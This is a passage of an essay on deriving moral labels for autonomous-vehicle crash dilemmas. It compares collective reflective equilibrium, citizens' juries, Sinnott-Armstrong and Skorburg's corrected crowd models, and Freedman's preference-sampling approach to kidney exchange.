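In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) use the Moral Machine as their case study. They argue that policymakers can't base policy directly on its data but shouldn't disregard the data either. Their method builds on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together.

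*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (2026), which is about studies that deliberately infect volunteers, describes the procedure in three steps:

1. Gather the views of the public and of experts, for example from surveys, citizens' juries and academic literature.
2. Screen these views for bias and prejudice, and give more weight to views that the public and experts share.
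3. Look for conclusions that are consistent with both the remaining preferences and the main ethical theories. Where the theories conflict, give weight to the preferences.

In Lin's dilemma of the girl and the grandmother, the label produced by this procedure can depend on the screening step. Researchers would first collect the public's preference for the young and the German commission's rule against distinctions by age. If they then decide that the preference is a prejudice against old people, they would discard it and record "make no distinction". If they decide that it reflects concern for the years of life a person would lose, they would keep it. Ethical theories disagree about whether those years should count, so the public's preference would carry weight and the label would probably be "spare the girl".

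*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether to change the theory or the intuition when the two conflict.

The method encourages researchers to ask both experts and the public. For infection studies, Grimwade and colleagues ran two online surveys, one for specialists and one for UK citizens. Researchers could run a similar pair of surveys on autonomous vehicle crashes.

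### Informing citizens before they answer

Researchers could also try to improve people's judgements before collecting them. In 1976, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a study from the same year that supported his hypothesis. More information may also change people's opinions about autonomous vehicle crashes.

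A citizens' jury would test this. Organisers could draw 100 residents by lot and have engineers explain what a car can detect. Lawyers and ethicists would then argue for different answers, and the residents would discuss the case in small groups before voting. The ballot for Lin's dilemma should include "treat them equally". The winning option would become the label, stored with the vote count for every option.

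A jury might settle ten such questions in a weekend, but it could never work through 26 million dilemmas. Its decisions would therefore be more useful as general rules, which programmers could write as labelling functions. In the jury theorem's terms, a good briefing should make members more competent but also less independent, since they all hear the same witnesses. Organisers could run several juries with different witnesses to check whether the briefing had determined the result.

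### Correcting a model trained on the crowd

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose training a model on the public's answers and then correcting it to predict what people would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial. They call this method artificial improved democracy, and they treat its predictions as evidence of what is right, not as a definition of it.

Their example is again kidney allocation. They begin by asking people which features of a patient should and should not affect the decision. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender and wealth should not. Researchers then edit the list, add features that ethicists consider relevant, and check the result with new participants. Next, they construct cases in which the features conflict, let people choose a patient or flip a coin, and fit a model to each person's choices.

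The corrections come from experiments. Researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and comparing their choices. They would look for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features and checking whether the weight of each feature changes.

In a driving version, researchers would first ask people whether gender and age should count. If most people said that gender should not, the researchers would remove it from the model and check for features that stand in for it. This would override the crowd's slight preference for sparing women, but by a standard the crowd accepts. The label for the girl and the grandmother would depend on what people said about age.

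Experts would still have considerable influence, because they edit the list of features and decide which changes of mind count as corrections. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. The is–ought objection also still applies. A prediction of what better-informed people would choose supports a moral conclusion only if such people tend to be right, and someone has to defend that premise.

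Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, argues that even a representative sample of the public would lack medical knowledge, and calls for research into methods that let domain experts correct or moderate the results. For vehicles, an engineer could reject a label that relies on information no sensor can supply, such as whether a pedestrian is a doctor.

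### Keeping the disagreement

All the labels so far name one outcome. Freedman argues that a single set of weights hides how much people disagree, and reanalyses the choices of the 289 kidney respondents to keep that information. The model scores each patient as

score = x · β + ε, with β drawn from a normal distribution

Here x records whether the patient is young, rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy, β is a list of weights for these features, and ε is a random error. Freedman estimates the average weights and how much they vary between people. Each time a new patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws a new set of weights, with common preferences drawn more often than unusual ones. It then uses these weights to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

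Freedman compared three programs in simulations of five years of matching, with 50 runs each. All three found kidneys for about 62% of patients. The program with one fixed set of weights almost always found a match for young, healthy patients who rarely drank, while the sampling program sometimes gave priority to others.

To measure how well each program satisfied people's preferences, Freedman ranked the eight patient types by the sampled weights, with 1 as the most preferred. The typical recipient's rank was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with fixed weights and 4.06 when the program did not use preferences. The design of this comparison favours sampling, because the ranks come from the random weights that only the sampling program uses.

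A car that sampled weights in this way would usually spare the girl and occasionally the grandmother. Storing percentages would be a simpler way to preserve disagreement. "Spare the younger" would become "74.5% spare the younger", and "spare women" would become "56% spare women". A regulator could then let a preference influence cars only if a large majority shared it, and otherwise require a rule that ignores who the people are, such as staying in lane.

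The percentages would have to come from a survey that lets people choose to treat everyone equally. Only a minority of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to save the young when they had that option, so the preference would fail a majority test that it might pass in a forced choice. Experts or legislators would also have to decide how large the majority must be, since the percentages don't determine that.
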